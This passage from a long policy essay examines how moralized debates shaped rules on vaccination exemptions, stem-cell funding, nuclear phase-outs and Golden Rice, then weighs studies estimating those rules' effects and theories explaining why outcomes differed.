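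Leicester had given up vaccinating every infant but still vaccinated the people in most danger. Its officials isolated smallpox patients and watched their contacts. According to Glover's 1894 article, *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester*, they also revaccinated the nurses, the sanitary inspectors and the other people in the patient's house. The campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s used a similar approach. This can work for smallpox because it spreads fairly slowly and its rash is easy to recognize. It would work much less well for measles, which people can pass on for days before the rash appears.

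In 1898 Parliament largely ended the repeated fines and let parents obtain an exemption if they satisfied magistrates that they had a conscientious objection. According to *Origin of “Conscientious Objection” in Health Care*, this was the first use of the term in health care, and the exemption covered parents who thought vaccination unsafe or ineffective. The law treated a belief about medical facts as a matter of conscience. Magistrates did not have to decide who was right about the medicine, but evidence of safety also gave them no reason to refuse an exemption.

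*The Vaccination Bill*, an article in The Hospital, called the measure "a Bill for the promotion of small-pox" and mocked ministers for thinking that less compulsion would lead to more vaccination. Official returns showed that the share of infants vaccinated rose over the next few years, so the ministers were right at first.

The exemption can't explain all of the rise in vaccination. The same Act sent doctors to families' homes and introduced a safer vaccine made from calves, and a smallpox epidemic in London in 1901 and 1902 frightened people. Fear alone could have a large effect. *Progress in State Medicine* (1903) reports that in Glasgow only 8,001 people over ten had themselves revaccinated between April and December 1900, despite more than 400 cases of smallpox. As the disease spread in 1901, over 400,000 people did.

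In 1907 Parliament made refusal much easier by letting parents sign a declaration in private instead of having to persuade a magistrate in public. *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907) put the cost at no more than one shilling and sixpence. Exemptions rose sharply and infant vaccination fell. *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws* (1913) called it "ludicrously illogical" to make vaccination compulsory and excuse anyone who objected, and observed that more and more people will take an easy way round a law.

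The first exemption probably helped to save the policy, because objectors no longer became martyrs but still had to make some effort to opt out. The second left vaccination compulsory mostly in name, and Parliament abolished the requirement in the 1940s. The catastrophe that doctors had predicted never came. A mild strain infected thousands of people a year in the 1920s but killed few, and inspecting ports and isolating patients helped to contain the deadly strain.

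### American schools and California's repeal

American states enforce vaccination mainly by making it a condition of going to school. Boston introduced the first such rule in 1827, for smallpox, and by 1981 every state had one, according to *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026) by KFF, an American health research organization. In 1905 the Supreme Court upheld a fine for refusing smallpox vaccination, and in 1922 it upheld a school requirement. Measles outbreaks drove much of the later expansion. Alaska and Los Angeles enforced stricter rules in 1976 and 1977 and had less measles afterwards. Federal officials then urged other states to follow.

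Every state exempts children for medical reasons. KFF counts 30 jurisdictions that add only a religious exemption, 15 that add both religious and personal-belief exemptions, and one, Minnesota, that adds only a personal-belief exemption. The effort required to claim an exemption varies, as it did in England before and after 1907. Oregon requires parents to receive counselling on the risks of disease and the benefits of vaccines, while in Texas they only have to submit a form.

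In December 2014 measles began to spread among visitors to Disneyland in California, eventually infecting more than 130 people in the state. The following year California abolished its personal-belief exemption, which had also covered religious objections. A boy recovering from leukaemia, who had been unable to get vaccinated, became a symbol of the duty to protect others. Opponents appealed to parents' authority and children's right to an education. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a lawyer and campaigner, compared the injuries he attributed to vaccines to a holocaust, and later apologized for the word.

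Some doctors then began to grant medical exemptions for reasons that professional guidelines did not recognize. California responded in 2019 by letting its health department review and cancel them. New York and Maine also abolished their non-medical exemptions that year, and about 73% of voters in a March 2020 referendum in Maine chose to keep the repeal. At that point a state could still tighten its vaccine law with support from both parties' voters.

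### Paying for injuries and withdrawing a vaccine

American officials have also treated harm from vaccines as a practical problem. In the early 1980s many parents sued manufacturers, claiming that the whooping cough vaccine had caused brain damage. Several companies stopped making it, and doctors feared shortages. In 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund, now financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue. A table lists recognized injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the family doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, but the government can show that something else did.

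The 1986 law recognized that if the state requires millions of children to accept a small risk for everyone's benefit, it owes something to the few who are harmed. Supporters of compulsion can easily overlook this obligation. But compensation didn't satisfy people who objected to compulsion itself. Barbara Loe Fisher helped found the parents' group that lobbied for the law, and according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* she has been working to end mandates since the early 1980s. Some opponents now cite the law's limits on lawsuits as evidence that manufacturers are unaccountable.

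In 1998 regulators approved a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999 a reporting system had collected 15 cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Federal officials told doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies estimated the risk at about 1 in 10,000. Two replacements came into use in 2006 and 2008, each after a trial of more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk of that size.

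The withdrawal made sense in the United States, where rotavirus killed only a few dozen children a year. In poorer countries it killed about 1 child in 300, so a vaccine with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a usually treatable complication could have saved many lives. But those countries were reluctant to use a product that Americans had rejected. Even a decision based entirely on evidence can therefore cause harm when governments apply it to people who face very different risks.

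### Condemning the unvaccinated

Large numbers of adults faced compulsion to be vaccinated against Covid-19. More than 75% of national jurisdictions treated unvaccinated people more strictly than vaccinated people at some point in 2021 and 2022, according to *A Global Index to Quantify Discrimination Resulting from COVID-19 Pandemic Response Policies*. The researchers openly oppose coercion, but the figure is based on a count of government policies.

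*Discriminatory attitudes against unvaccinated people during the pandemic* (Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen, 2023) measured hostility between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in 21 countries. The 15,233 participants saw profiles of fictional people who varied in vaccination status, nationality and other features, and answered questions such as how they would feel if the person married into their family. Vaccinated participants were as hostile to the unvaccinated as people commonly are to immigrants and minorities. Unvaccinated participants showed almost no hostility in return, except for some dislike in Germany and the United States. Hostility was stronger in countries with stronger norms of cooperation, which fits the idea that people saw those who refused the vaccine as failing to do their share.

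Some of this hostility may have been a reasonable response to danger, since an unvaccinated guest was more likely to bring the virus to a family gathering. *Polarization in the COVID‐19 pandemic* reports that, among vaccinated people surveyed, concern for public health and hatred of the unvaccinated each predicted support for excluding the unvaccinated from public places. Unvaccinated people in the study directed more of their hatred at the government.

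The argument that unvaccinated people endangered others also weakened. By early 2022 the Omicron variant was dominant, and vaccine protection against infection with it faded within months, although the vaccines still prevented many severe illnesses. This made it harder to defend excluding unvaccinated people from restaurants. A government that had justified the rule as a way to reduce transmission could have dropped it on that evidence, but giving it up was harder for people who had come to see refusing the vaccine as a sign of bad character.

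It is less certain that condemnation hardened people's refusal. *If it wasn't forced upon me* is based on interviews with unvaccinated people in a Californian county, who described the messages and restrictions as stigmatizing. The title comes from a participant who said they would have given the vaccine "a second thought" without the pressure. People can easily be wrong about what they would have done, and blaming the pressure is more comfortable than admitting to fear or doubt.

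### The values of people who hesitate

*Association of moral values with vaccine hesitancy* (Amin et al., 2017) surveyed American parents about which moral concerns mattered most to them. Highly hesitant parents were about twice as likely as the least hesitant to put strong emphasis on purity and on liberty. Emphasis on care for others and fairness, the values behind most appeals to protect the community, did not differ between the groups.

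Later findings are less consistent. *Why we should care about moral foundations* reports two studies on Covid-19 in Canada, Britain and the United States. In the first, people who valued purity were less willing to vaccinate, while in the second, people who valued liberty were less willing. *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, a review, also links reluctance to concern about harm, which fits parents who fear side effects. As with opposition to GM food, a questionnaire about values can't show whether someone refuses on principle or because they think the product is dangerous.

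It is also unclear how officials should use these findings. *Using moral foundations in government communication to reduce vaccine hesitancy* compared the wording of Dutch vaccination leaflets from 2011 to 2019 with the national vaccination register. Uptake was higher when the leaflets used more language about liberty, but also when they used more language about authority, which hesitant people tend to value less. Nine years of leaflets are a small sample, and many other things could have changed parents' decisions over that time.

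### How the parties divided

President Trump's first administration paid for much of the development of the Covid-19 vaccines, so Republicans had reason to be proud of them. Yet by late 2021 about nine in ten Democrats had received a dose, compared with about six in ten Republicans. That December, some members of a friendly audience booed Trump when he said he had had a booster.

The division then spread to childhood vaccines. Pollsters asked Americans whether parents should be able to refuse the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine for children in public schools even if this put others at risk. Among Republicans and Republican-leaning people, the share who said yes rose from 20% in 2019 to 44% in December 2022. It hardly changed among Democrats. Respondents had to weigh a parent's right against a duty to others, so their answers suggest that many Republicans had changed their view of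 compulsion, though not necessarily of the vaccine.

Ordinary voters are less divided than these figures might suggest. KFF Health News cites a 2025 poll in which 81% of parents supported school vaccine requirements. State governments are more sharply divided. By January 2026, every state with a Democratic governor and four with Republican governors had announced that they would stop following federal advice on childhood vaccines, according to KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026).

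### Federal and state rules in late 2026

Kennedy became health secretary in February 2025 and in June dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11. Doctors' groups were already suing, and in March the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2026) temporarily blocked the change. The judge also suspended 13 of the new committee's 15 members, according to History of Vaccines, an educational website. YubaNet, a news site, reports that the ruling also halted the committee's votes, including one to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot for every newborn. The government appealed, and the case was still open in October.

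On August 10 President Trump signed an executive order that again named 11 diseases for universal vaccination. According to the American Hospital Association, it called for doctors to give vaccines at separate visits where feasible and for three single shots to replace the MMR vaccine once they exist. More visits would give families more chances to miss a dose and would leave children unprotected for longer. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Executive Order Cuts Recommended Childhood Vaccines Down to 11* (2026) reports that the order also directs the Justice Department to sue over state laws that it considers violations of parental authority or religious freedom. Such suits may be hard to win, because in 2026 a federal appeals court upheld New York's repeal of its religious exemption.

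The federal government can't set school vaccine requirements, and KFF found in August that no state had changed its policy to match the order. But at least nine states have made non-medical exemptions easier to get since 2025. West Virginia's governor tried to create religious and personal-belief exemptions by executive order, and the state's Supreme Court has put them on hold while it considers the case.

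Florida's leaders went furthest. In September 2025 the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, promised to end every vaccine mandate, saying each one "drips with disdain and slavery". The Republican speaker of the state House refused to bring the issue to a vote, citing concern about measles and polio in schools. In August 2026 the health department proposed a regulation that would drop the vaccine requirements for hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. WGCU's *Florida seeks repeal of four required vaccines for schools* (2026) reports that the proposal would also extend the religious exemption to moral beliefs.

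The department chose those four because state law lets it decide on them, which had little to do with the danger of each disease. Only the legislature can drop the vaccine requirements for measles, polio, diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. The proposal would therefore end the requirement for Hib, which can spread between pupils, but leave the one for tetanus, which can't. Officials removed the moral exemption before a hearing in October, according to *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration’s proposed vax rule* (Sexton, 2026). *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates* (Pedersen, 2026) reports that they paused the plan later that month after a legal petition.

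Measles has meanwhile returned on a scale not seen for decades.

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed US measles cases | 2,288 in 2025 | More than 5,400 in 2026, to mid-November |
| Kindergartners with two MMR doses | 95.2% in 2019–2020 | 92.4% in 2025–2026 |
| Kindergartners with an exemption | 3.6% in 2024–2025 | 4.2% in 2025–2026 |

On November 17, 2026, international health officials declared that the United States had lost the measles-free status it gained in 2000. The Associated Press's *Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico* (2026) reports ten deaths in 2026, while Michaud reports eight.

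### Separating the causes

The most recent federal changes can't explain most of this. Vaccination rates were falling well before Kennedy took office. According to HealthDay's *Measles cases set 35-year US record with months to go in 2026* (2026), half of the year's measles cases were in people aged 5 to 19 and 30% were in adults. Many patients had therefore missed their vaccines years earlier.

False claims can do great damage even without a dispute over compulsion. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which the journal later retracted. The share of English two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% six years after the paper was published. Britain had no vaccine mandate, and the main parties did not divide over MMR. In the United States, almost 20% of adults told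 KFF in 2025 that the measles vaccine was probably or definitely more dangerous than the disease.

Distrust of health officials makes false claims about vaccines easier to believe, but its separate effect is hard to measure because distrustful people also tend to hear more of these claims and dislike mandates more. An annual survey question about trust can't show whether the distrust came first.

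Political leadership also matters. During a measles outbreak centred on New York in 2018 and 2019, President Trump urged parents to vaccinate their children. Local officials required vaccination in the affected areas and fined parents who refused, and the outbreak ended in under a year. In August 2026 Trump said that when the three vaccines in the MMR shot are combined, "there could be a possibility they're quite lethal" (Mitchell, *Trump Adds Flexibility to Childhood Vaccine Schedule in Attempt to Combat Autism*, 2026). Decades of research have found the combined vaccine safe, according to Scientific American's *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule* (2026). The two outbreaks also differed in size and in the money available to health departments, so comparing them doesn't measure the president's influence. The booing in 2021 suggests that Trump was partly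 following his supporters' opinions.

Moral language alone does not explain the party split well. Campaigners have appealed to liberty and bodily purity since the 1850s, and Americans argued about conscience exemptions for decades without dividing by party. The appeal to liberty has probably had more effect on which measures officials are willing to use. In January 2026 the CDC's deputy director, Ralph Abraham, said of communities that chose not to vaccinate, "That's their personal freedom." Michaud found little evidence that the states hit hardest in 2025 had tried the mandates, school restrictions and fines that New York used. Officials who believe people have a right to refuse a vaccine have a reason to avoid such measures, even if they agree that the vaccine is safe.

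## Measured effects of the rules on health, cost and research

To measure a rule's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened under a different rule. Health officials can count measles cases, for example, but not the cases there would have been under another law. Researchers have made such estimates for the American limits on stem-cell funding, the nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan, the delay of Golden Rice, and exemptions from school vaccination. Most of these estimates suggest that restricting the technology did substantial harm, but they vary widely in quality.

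### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Researchers usually estimate a law's effect by comparing the change in a state that adopted it with the change in a similar state that did not, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose the vaccination rate rises from 90% to 94% in the state with the law and from 90% to 92% in the other. Researchers would attribute two percentage points of the increase to the law, assuming that the other two would have happened without it.

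The comparison fails if the two states would have diverged even without the law, perhaps because one had a frightening outbreak. It also fails if people anticipated the law and changed their behaviour early, or if the law affected the comparison state too.

Sometimes no suitable comparison exists, because a country has only one electricity grid or one national policy. Researchers then simulate what would have happened under different rules. These simulations can be very detailed, but their results depend on what the modellers assume people would have done.

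### American stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding to embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. To measure the policy's effect, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared how often American authors and authors abroad cited 16 papers that had founded the field.

American scientists might have lost ground for other reasons, so the team made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Americans had also pioneered that 1998 breakthrough, and no policy restricted it. Furman and colleagues decided against using research on adult and animal stem cells as their main comparison, though it seems a more natural choice, because scientists who could not get money for embryonic cells might have moved into that work. This would have raised output in the comparison group and exaggerated the damage.

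Americans produced 35–40% fewer papers than expected from the comparison. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007.

Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere did not. The policy also had less effect on papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues. Leading universities such as Harvard had raised private money, which let their scientists use newer cell lines as long as they kept that work in laboratories separate from anything the government paid for. State governments promised money too, but they made their first research grants only in December 2005, so those grants cannot have started the recovery. The policy therefore had its most lasting effect on scientists without rich donors or foreign partners.

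The size of the initial fall is less certain than its timing. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their commitment to embryonic stem cell research, which would have widened the gap even if American output had not changed. Counting citations to older papers also misses research that did not build on them. The expected level reflects scientists' hopes under President Clinton, whose administration invited grant applications but never funded any. Bush's policy was the first to release federal money for this work, so it would look more generous if compared with the 1990s. The evidence does not show whether patients lost a treatment.

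### The German phase-out

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) simulates how Germany would have generated electricity if it had kept its reactors. It uses a model trained on hourly records from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. Comparing the model's results with and without the closed reactors shows that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

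The 2019 working paper estimated the cost at about $12 billion (nearly €11 billion) a year. The published version gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion. Both attribute most of the cost to deaths from air pollution. Even the top of the published range is about a quarter below the original total, which suggests that such estimates are imprecise.

The $12 billion total depends heavily on the value placed on a life. The working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and attributed just over 70% of the total to them, or nearly $8 million per death. Halving that value would reduce the total to about $8 billion.

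Closing the reactors did remove the risk of an accident at them. The world's reactors have run for very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That suggests a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, or 1 in 1,000 a year for ten reactors, roughly the number Germany had closed by the end of 2017.

Estimates of the cost of a major nuclear accident vary widely. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about €180 billion. France's nuclear safety institute estimated €430 billion for a major accident in France. A 2011 study for Germany's renewable-energy association arrived at about €6 trillion, more than Germany produces in a year.

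| Damage from one accident | Expected cost at 1 in 1,000 a year | Yearly cost of the phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| €180 billion | €0.18 billion | €3–8 billion |
| €430 billion | €0.43 billion | €3–8 billion |
| €6 trillion | €6 billion | €3–8 billion |

The phase-out roughly breaks even only under the last figure, which comes from an industry that competes with nuclear power. If an accident did as much damage as Fukushima, the yearly chance of one would have to be between 1 in 60 and 1 in 22 for the phase-out to break even.

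Comparing deaths avoids the argument over money. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year would have to kill 1.1 million people to match, on average, the 1,100 deaths a year from pollution. Most estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl range from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands.

The saving on nuclear waste is also modest, because Germany already has decades of waste to store. Power companies paid the state about €24 billion in 2017 to take over storage for the whole programme. Spread over all the electricity the reactors ever produced, that comes to a few hundred million euros for each year of running ten reactors.

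Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. This conclusion applies to anyone who judges a risk by multiplying damage by probability. Someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes, as Germany's ethics commission did, could still prefer closure, but only if that extra weight were very large.

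### Did the phase-out speed up wind and solar power?

A more practical objection is that closing reactors made room for renewables. *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power*, from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to Germany's Greens, makes this argument. According to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, renewables generated more than enough power between 2011 and 2017 to replace what the closed reactors had produced.

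But if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal. The objection works only if Germany built most of that capacity because of the closures. Germany would probably have built most of it anyway, since it had guaranteed prices for renewable power since 2000 and output was already growing quickly before Fukushima. The closures may have sped up construction somewhat, but *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

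Newer estimates cover the closure of all 17 reactors. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if the reactors had stayed open, fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6% of Germany's electricity in 2023 instead of 46.92%. In *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, WePlanet, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, first estimated 19,200 early deaths from the extra pollution. It raised the estimate to 24,000 in a revised edition.

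These figures are less reliable than those of Jarvis and colleagues, because WePlanet assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all the lost nuclear power. Its estimate of €74 billion for the extra carbon dioxide may also be too high. WePlanet multiplied the extra emissions by the price of a European emissions permit, but the European Union caps total emissions from power plants and heavy industry. When German coal plants used more permits, other companies may have had to emit less. This problem does not affect the estimates of deaths, because the cap does not protect people from the coal plants' soot.

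### Electricity prices and deaths in Japan

Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, and power companies replaced them with imported fuel. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used data from 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014 to test whether people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes properly. Electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, but by 15% in Chugoku, which had hardly used it. The government approved the increases at different times, so the researchers could compare cities just before and after each increase.

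When the price of electricity rose by 10%, households used about 3% less of it about two months later, after the bill had arrived. Each hour below freezing raised a city's monthly deaths by about 0.028%, and a 10% price rise added another 0.01%. Neidell and colleagues found no such effect in mild or hot weather. Most air conditioners in Japan both heat and cool, but people in these cities may have been more willing to cut back on heating because they could put on more clothes.

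From these figures the team calculated 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. A rough version of the calculation shows where the number comes from:

- The cities had about 36 million people and 25,000 deaths in an average month.
- They had an average of 173 hours below freezing each year.
- Prices were 5.8% higher on average, which adds about 0.0058% to monthly deaths for each of those hours.

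Multiplying 25,000 by 173 and by 0.0058% gives about 250 deaths a year. The team's figure is somewhat higher, partly because more people die in a winter month than in an average month.

The number of freezing hours matters most, and it depends heavily on Sapporo, in the far north, which has about 2,000 such hours a year, while the cities around Osaka have about 30. Sapporo has only about 5% of the people in the sample but accounts for roughly 60% of the average of 173 hours. Yet homes in the north more often use kerosene or gas, so electricity prices should matter less there. Neidell and colleagues still found an effect of price on deaths when they left out the northern cities, which is good evidence that the effect is real. But if the effect is weaker in Sapporo than elsewhere, the total is too high.

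Neidell and colleagues also attribute the whole price rise to the shutdown. Okinawa had no nuclear power, but its prices still rose by 14%, partly because oil had become more expensive.

The study is best known for the claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident did. This claim appears in the abstract of the first version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). The revised version keeps it in the text but drops it from the abstract. The accident's toll of 1,362 combines a projected 130 deaths from radiation with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation. This is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths from higher prices that the researchers estimated for 28% of the population. The claim is true only after they scale up their result to the whole country, which gives over 4,500 deaths.

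Judging the shutdown requires comparing the deaths from higher prices with the deaths another accident would have caused, multiplied by its probability, which the study doesn't estimate. Deaths from the accident that had already happened are the wrong comparison, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from it.

### The cost of delaying Golden Rice

In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in approving Golden Rice had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of healthy life in India. They also used the delay to measure the opposition's power. They assumed that a government approves a crop once the benefits outweigh the costs it perceives, including political ones. Because India had not approved Golden Rice in a decade, they inferred that the perceived costs were at least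 $199 million a year.

The estimated health benefit is the product of several factors. Suppose a child eats 100 grams of rice containing 1,000 micrograms of beta-carotene, and the body makes one unit of vitamin A from every four units of beta-carotene. The child gets about 160 micrograms of vitamin A if storage and cooking destroy 35% of the beta-carotene, but only 50 if they destroy 80%. A typical toddler needs about 210 a day. The total benefit also depends on how many families buy the rice and keep eating it, which nobody could observe in a country where no farmer grew it.

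Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006) estimated that Golden Rice would remove about 59% of the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India on optimistic assumptions, and about 9% on pessimistic ones. Even the lower figure amounts to about 200,000 years of healthy life a year. Wesseler and Zilberman's total averages 140,000 healthy years a year, so it does not depend on the rice working unusually well.

Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate depends on Golden Rice having been ready. The prototype of 2000 contained very little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading version yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. The social scientists Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover have argued that such breeding problems, rather than activists, caused most of the delay. Supporters of the crop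 reply that strict rules on field trials slowed the breeding. Both could be right, but Wesseler and Zilberman's method cannot separate the two explanations because it counts every reason for delay as a perceived cost. The developers also sought approval in the Philippines and Bangladesh first, so India was not simply refusing a finished product.

The assumed number of deaths is uncertain too. Early trials found that vitamin A capsules cut child deaths by almost a quarter. A trial among a million children in northern India, published in 2013, found a reduction of only about 4%, which could have been chance. Its critics doubt that enough children received the capsules. Delay probably did some harm, especially after the Philippines approved a finished variety in 2021, but the 1.4 million figure is not a reliable measure of that harm.

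### Vaccine exemptions and California's repeal

Some of the evidence that vaccine exemptions spread disease comes from individual records. Feikin and colleagues (2000) found that Colorado schoolchildren with exemptions were 22 times as likely to catch measles as vaccinated children, and about six times as likely to catch whooping cough. They also traced at least 11% of the measles cases among vaccinated children in outbreaks to contact with an exempt child, which directly supports the argument that refusing a vaccine puts other people at risk.

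Omer and colleagues (2006) found that from 1986 to 2004, states that granted vaccine exemptions easily had about 50% more whooping cough than states that made them harder to get, after adjusting for other differences. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the law itself, because parents who distrust vaccines may vote for easy exemptions as well as use them, and some states report whooping cough more thoroughly than others.

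California's repeal of its personal-belief exemption, which took effect in 2016, offers a better test because most other states did not change their laws. Nyathi and colleagues (2019) built a "synthetic" California, a weighted mixture of other states that matched California's record before the repeal. Compared with this mixture, the share of kindergartners with the measles vaccine rose by 3.3 percentage points. Non-medical exemptions fell by 2.4 points and medical ones rose by 0.4, offsetting about a sixth of the drop. State records show medical exemptions rising from about 0.2% of kindergartners before the repeal to 0.9% by the third school year after it.

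The vaccination rate rose by more than the fall in exemptions can explain. California had also begun to press schools to stop admitting children who had no exemption but were behind on their vaccines. The share of kindergartners with all required vaccines rose from 90.4% to 92.8% in the year before the repeal, then to about 95.6% in its first year. Some of the increase therefore came from ordinary enforcement, which required no argument about conscience. These studies also measure vaccination rather than illness, although an increase of this size matters for a disease as contagious as measles.

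Forecasts of illness have been less successful. In April 2025, Kiang and colleagues published a simulation in which measles took about 21 years to become re-established in the United States at the vaccination rates of the time. Nineteen months later, in November 2026, the Associated Press reported that international health officials no longer considered measles eliminated in the country. The official threshold may not match the model's, and vaccination has fallen further since the simulation was published, but the danger was clearly nearer than the average forecast suggested.

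### A benefit from the campaign against fallout

Supporters of school vaccination appeal to a duty to protect others, so California's repeal is partly a case of a morally driven rule that improved health. The end of nuclear testing in the air is another. *This Is Only a Test?* (Black and colleagues, 2019) compared Norwegians exposed to different amounts of fallout before birth, depending on the month and place. Those with more exposure later had lower intelligence test scores, less schooling and lower earnings.

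Norway had no test site, and the doses were low. The results support Linus Pauling's warning about children not yet born, although they concern brain development rather than the cancers and inherited defects that dominated the debate. They measure the harm from fallout, not the effect of the 1963 treaty, since the superpowers might eventually have moved their tests underground without it. But they show that the treaty addressed a real hazard, decades before anyone could measure the harm to brain development.

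### Effects of rules and effects of moralization

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Germany burned more coal than it would have with its reactors open, and people died as a result. California's repeal raised vaccination, and American stem-cell research fell behind for a few years before the best-funded laboratories caught up. The totals for Japan and Golden Rice depend so much on scaling and timing that they are better read as evidence of harm than as counts of victims.

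None of these studies isolates moralization as the cause of a rule. Each compares outcomes with and without a rule, and the German coal plants would have produced the same soot if engineers had closed the reactors for technical reasons. Japan's reactors stopped after a disaster, which might have closed them without any moral campaign. Economists also choose what to study, and a popular ban with suspected hidden drawbacks is a more attractive subject than a routine rule that works. To measure the effect of moralization, researchers would need places that faced the same hazard and had similar parties, industries and courts, but differed in whether people treated the hazard as a moral issue.

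## Explanations of why the outcomes differed

Social scientists have offered several explanations of why one country writes a lasting, workable rule for a disputed technology while another ends up with a misdirected ban or a partisan fight. Most explain one or two cases well and fail on others. Whether political parties have taken sides is the best predictor of which rules last, but it is poor at predicting whether they fit the hazard.

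### Frightening examples and convenient allies

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the finding that people judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example. People who know little about a danger copy what others seem to believe, and people with doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each expression of alarm makes the danger seem more plausible, and activists can start the process deliberately by publicizing a striking case. The resulting rule may outlast the evidence for it, because a lone doubter who speaks up becomes unpopular without changing many minds. If this is right, rules should follow vivid events more closely than they follow the size of the hazard.

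Germany's response to Fukushima fits this explanation well. The government suspended reactors within days, and its ethics commission accepted that the risk had not changed. But Germany had first passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, so the accident revived an earlier policy. Recombinant DNA fits less well, because alarm spread in 1976 but officials were relaxing the rules by the end of 1978.

Kuran and Sunstein also argue that the same facts can lead to "vastly different outcomes", citing French and American nuclear power, and European and American reactions to GM food. This makes their theory hard to test. It explains how two countries could reach different outcomes, but not why France and the United States each reached the one they did. Sunstein's *Precautions against What* (2005) applies the same reasoning to differences between nations and has the same problem.

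In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues reply to Sunstein that disputes over risk are often contests between ways of life, not just mistakes that experts should correct. The American split over vaccines supports this view. Democrats and Republicans lived through the same pandemic but came to different conclusions about compulsory vaccination. Kuran and Sunstein point out that a wave of alarm can stay within one group, but they would still need to explain why the groups were political parties.

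The economist Bruce Yandle looked instead at who profits. In many American states, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they shut legal competitors for a day. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that lasting regulation needs both groups. Campaigners supply a respectable reason, while businesses supply money and care mainly about the details. His examples include the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made new coal-fired power plants install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed it, as did the producers of dirty coal, because it removed their rivals' advantage.

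In some cases, companies seem to have had a commercial reason to favor strict regulation. Biogen preferred a strict, settled ordinance in Cambridge to the risk of another fight, and German renewable-energy companies competed with the reactors that the Greens wanted to close. But no industry obviously profited from the 1963 test-ban treaty or Germany's embryo law, and both have lasted for decades. Seed companies lost the European dispute over GM crops even though they had a great deal of money at stake.

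A less famous part of Yandle's argument explains the outcomes better. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle observed that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because they are easy to enforce and leave few decisions to get wrong. This helps to explain the appeal of a 14-day limit on embryo research. Yandle also expected support for a rule to weaken when technology or prices changed, and several governments did reconsider nuclear power after gas prices rose in 2022.

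### Parties, institutions and national habits

*The Two Worlds of Morality Politics*, by Green-Pedersen, Engeli and Larsen, compares how Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Denmark and Britain handled issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Its theory is that parties treat new moral issues as part of their existing competition over religion, and rarely take them up in countries without such competition. The theory is more about party conflict than about how strict the laws are. Britain and Denmark, which have no strong religious parties, ended up with less permissive laws than the Netherlands and Spain, perhaps because British and Danish secular parties had no religious opponent to campaign against.

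Britain's free votes on embryo research fit this account. The American fight over stem-cell funding also fits, if Donley Studlar is right to put the United States among the religious countries. Studlar argues this in a book edited by Engeli and colleagues, citing the "God gap" between American parties.

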